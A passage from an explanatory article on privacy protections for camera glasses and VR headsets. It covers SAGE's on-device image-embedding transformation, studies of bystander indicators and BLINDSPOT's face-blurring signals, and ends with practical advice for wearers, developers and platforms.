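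*SAGE* keeps the picture on the glasses. The glasses convert it into the lists of numbers that a vision-language model uses internally, and a small trained component alters these numbers to remove private details while keeping what the model needs to answer questions. The glasses then compress the result and send it. In *SAGE*'s traffic example, the model should be able to answer a question about the road without receiving the number plate of the car in front.

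The researchers ran their system on Mentra Live glasses. Compared with an earlier protected version, it cut processing on the glasses from 16.0 to 9.7 seconds per request and made the data packet 97% smaller. It kept about 86% of the earlier version's performance on useful questions. When the researchers asked the model directly for private information, its reply contained the right answer 10.9% of the time, compared with 11.0% for the earlier version.

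Nearly ten seconds is a long wait for someone who wants to know what a road sign means, and more complicated answers would take longer. The 10.9% figure covers only direct questions to the model. A company that received the packets could train its own classifier on them or try to reconstruct the picture, and *SAGE* lists both as threats. The assistant's provider would also have to accept altered data in place of pictures. A provider that trains its models on customers' pictures, as Meta does, would have a reason to refuse.

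### Signals for bystanders

None of these protections alerts people in front of the camera to its presence. Most camera glasses rely on a small light for this. *Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes the white light on Ray-Ban Stories, the predecessor of the Ray-Ban Meta, as hard to see in bright surroundings and meaningless to people who do not know the product. A light also does not help someone who is facing away, reading or unable to see it.

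Bukhari, Sajid and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality*, looked for signals that would reach distracted people. Eight people familiar with privacy research proposed designs, including a screen on the front of the device, a tone that grows louder, and a notification on the phones of everyone nearby. Seven others then rated five designs for situations such as filling in a form at a bank while someone beside them records. The raters found purely visual signals much less useful for distracted people and preferred combinations of light, sound and phone alerts in private situations. These results are a reason to test such signals but don't show that they work, because the raters only read descriptions and the researchers had calculated that they needed 28 people.

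Another approach lets bystanders tell the camera what they want. Al Aaraj and Markopoulou (2025), in *BLINDSPOT*, built a system that blurs a person's face in the video, before the device stores or sends it, if that person signals for it. They compared three ways to signal:

| Signal | What the bystander needs | Range | Accuracy | Discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiping a hand across the face | Nothing | Up to 3 metres | Low | Low |
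| Blinking light on a badge | A cheap LED device | Medium | High | Medium |
| Radio tag | An expensive ultra-wideband tag | High | High | High |

The system checks that each signal comes from close to the face it refers to, so that one person cannot easily change the setting for another. It does not need to identify anyone, unlike earlier systems in which people registered their faces in a database. The hand gesture takes effect in about 0.16 seconds and the radio tag in about two seconds. At 30 frames a second, a two-second delay leaves a face visible in 60 frames unless the device blurs everyone by default.

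The researchers ran the system on a Google Pixel 8 Pro phone, which has more computing power and a larger battery than a pair of glasses. The system protects only faces, so a recording would still contain the person's voice, clothes and way of walking. Its main limitation is that the recording device must run the software. Someone who has disabled the light on a pair of glasses to film people secretly would disable this as well. A bystander also has to notice the camera before using the hand gesture.

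Wang and colleagues asked 525 people in China (232 current or potential wearers and 293 bystanders) about six imagined situations that varied by place and by how well the people knew each other. Bystanders wanted significantly more control over how wearers shared recordings, and more say before recording began, than wearers were willing to give. In sensitive situations, 65% to 90% of bystanders said they would do something to protect themselves. People may react less strongly in real situations when a friend is wearing the glasses.

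The researchers then asked 20 people to rate 12 protections. Signals that people notice also interrupt conversations. Gestures and tags give bystanders control but make them responsible for protecting their own privacy. Automatic blurring spares bystanders that effort but takes the decision away from both them and the wearer, and systems that hold wearers accountable may require people to identify themselves. Wang and colleagues conclude that the right protection depends on the place. They suggest simple visible signals in public spaces, some form of agreement in semi-public ones, and automatic protection in sensitive ones. Automatic protection is clearly better in a changing room, where nobody should have to wear a tag or gesture to a stranger.

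### What wearers, developers and platforms can do now

Wearers can refuse gaze, camera and room-data permissions to apps that do not obviously need them, and turn off eye tracking if they do not use it. They cannot refuse to share head movements with a VR game, but they can avoid uploading motion recordings to public leaderboards, which supplied the data for the largest identification experiment. Separate earphones should stop an app from picking up a caller's card number through the headset's motion sensors. Quest owners can leave voice-recording storage off. Owners of camera glasses can put them in a case before undressing or opening a banking app, because the assistant sometimes starts by mistake.

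Developers can request a user's selections instead of a gaze stream whenever a feature allows it. If a game adjusts its difficulty to the player's attention, it can do the calculation on the headset and discard the result after the session. Studios that want usage statistics can collect totals with differentially private noise, which reduces accuracy only slightly when they have many players. They should also check which data their advertising and analytics kits can read, and tell players what they infer as well as what they collect.

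Platforms can do the most, because they control the data before any app receives it. A platform could offer foveated rendering without giving the app gaze coordinates, whereas Unity's current method on Android makes a studio request the most precise gaze permission available. Withholding the coordinates would not stop an app from measuring frame timing, so the platform would also need to watch for that. Meta could ask for consent to hand and body tracking in each app, as it does for the microphone, though this would be less convenient. If a platform adds noise to gaze data, it should protect head and hand data at the same time and test the result against an attacker who knows the method. Otherwise the noise may slow down every wearer's gaze controls without hiding anyone's identity.
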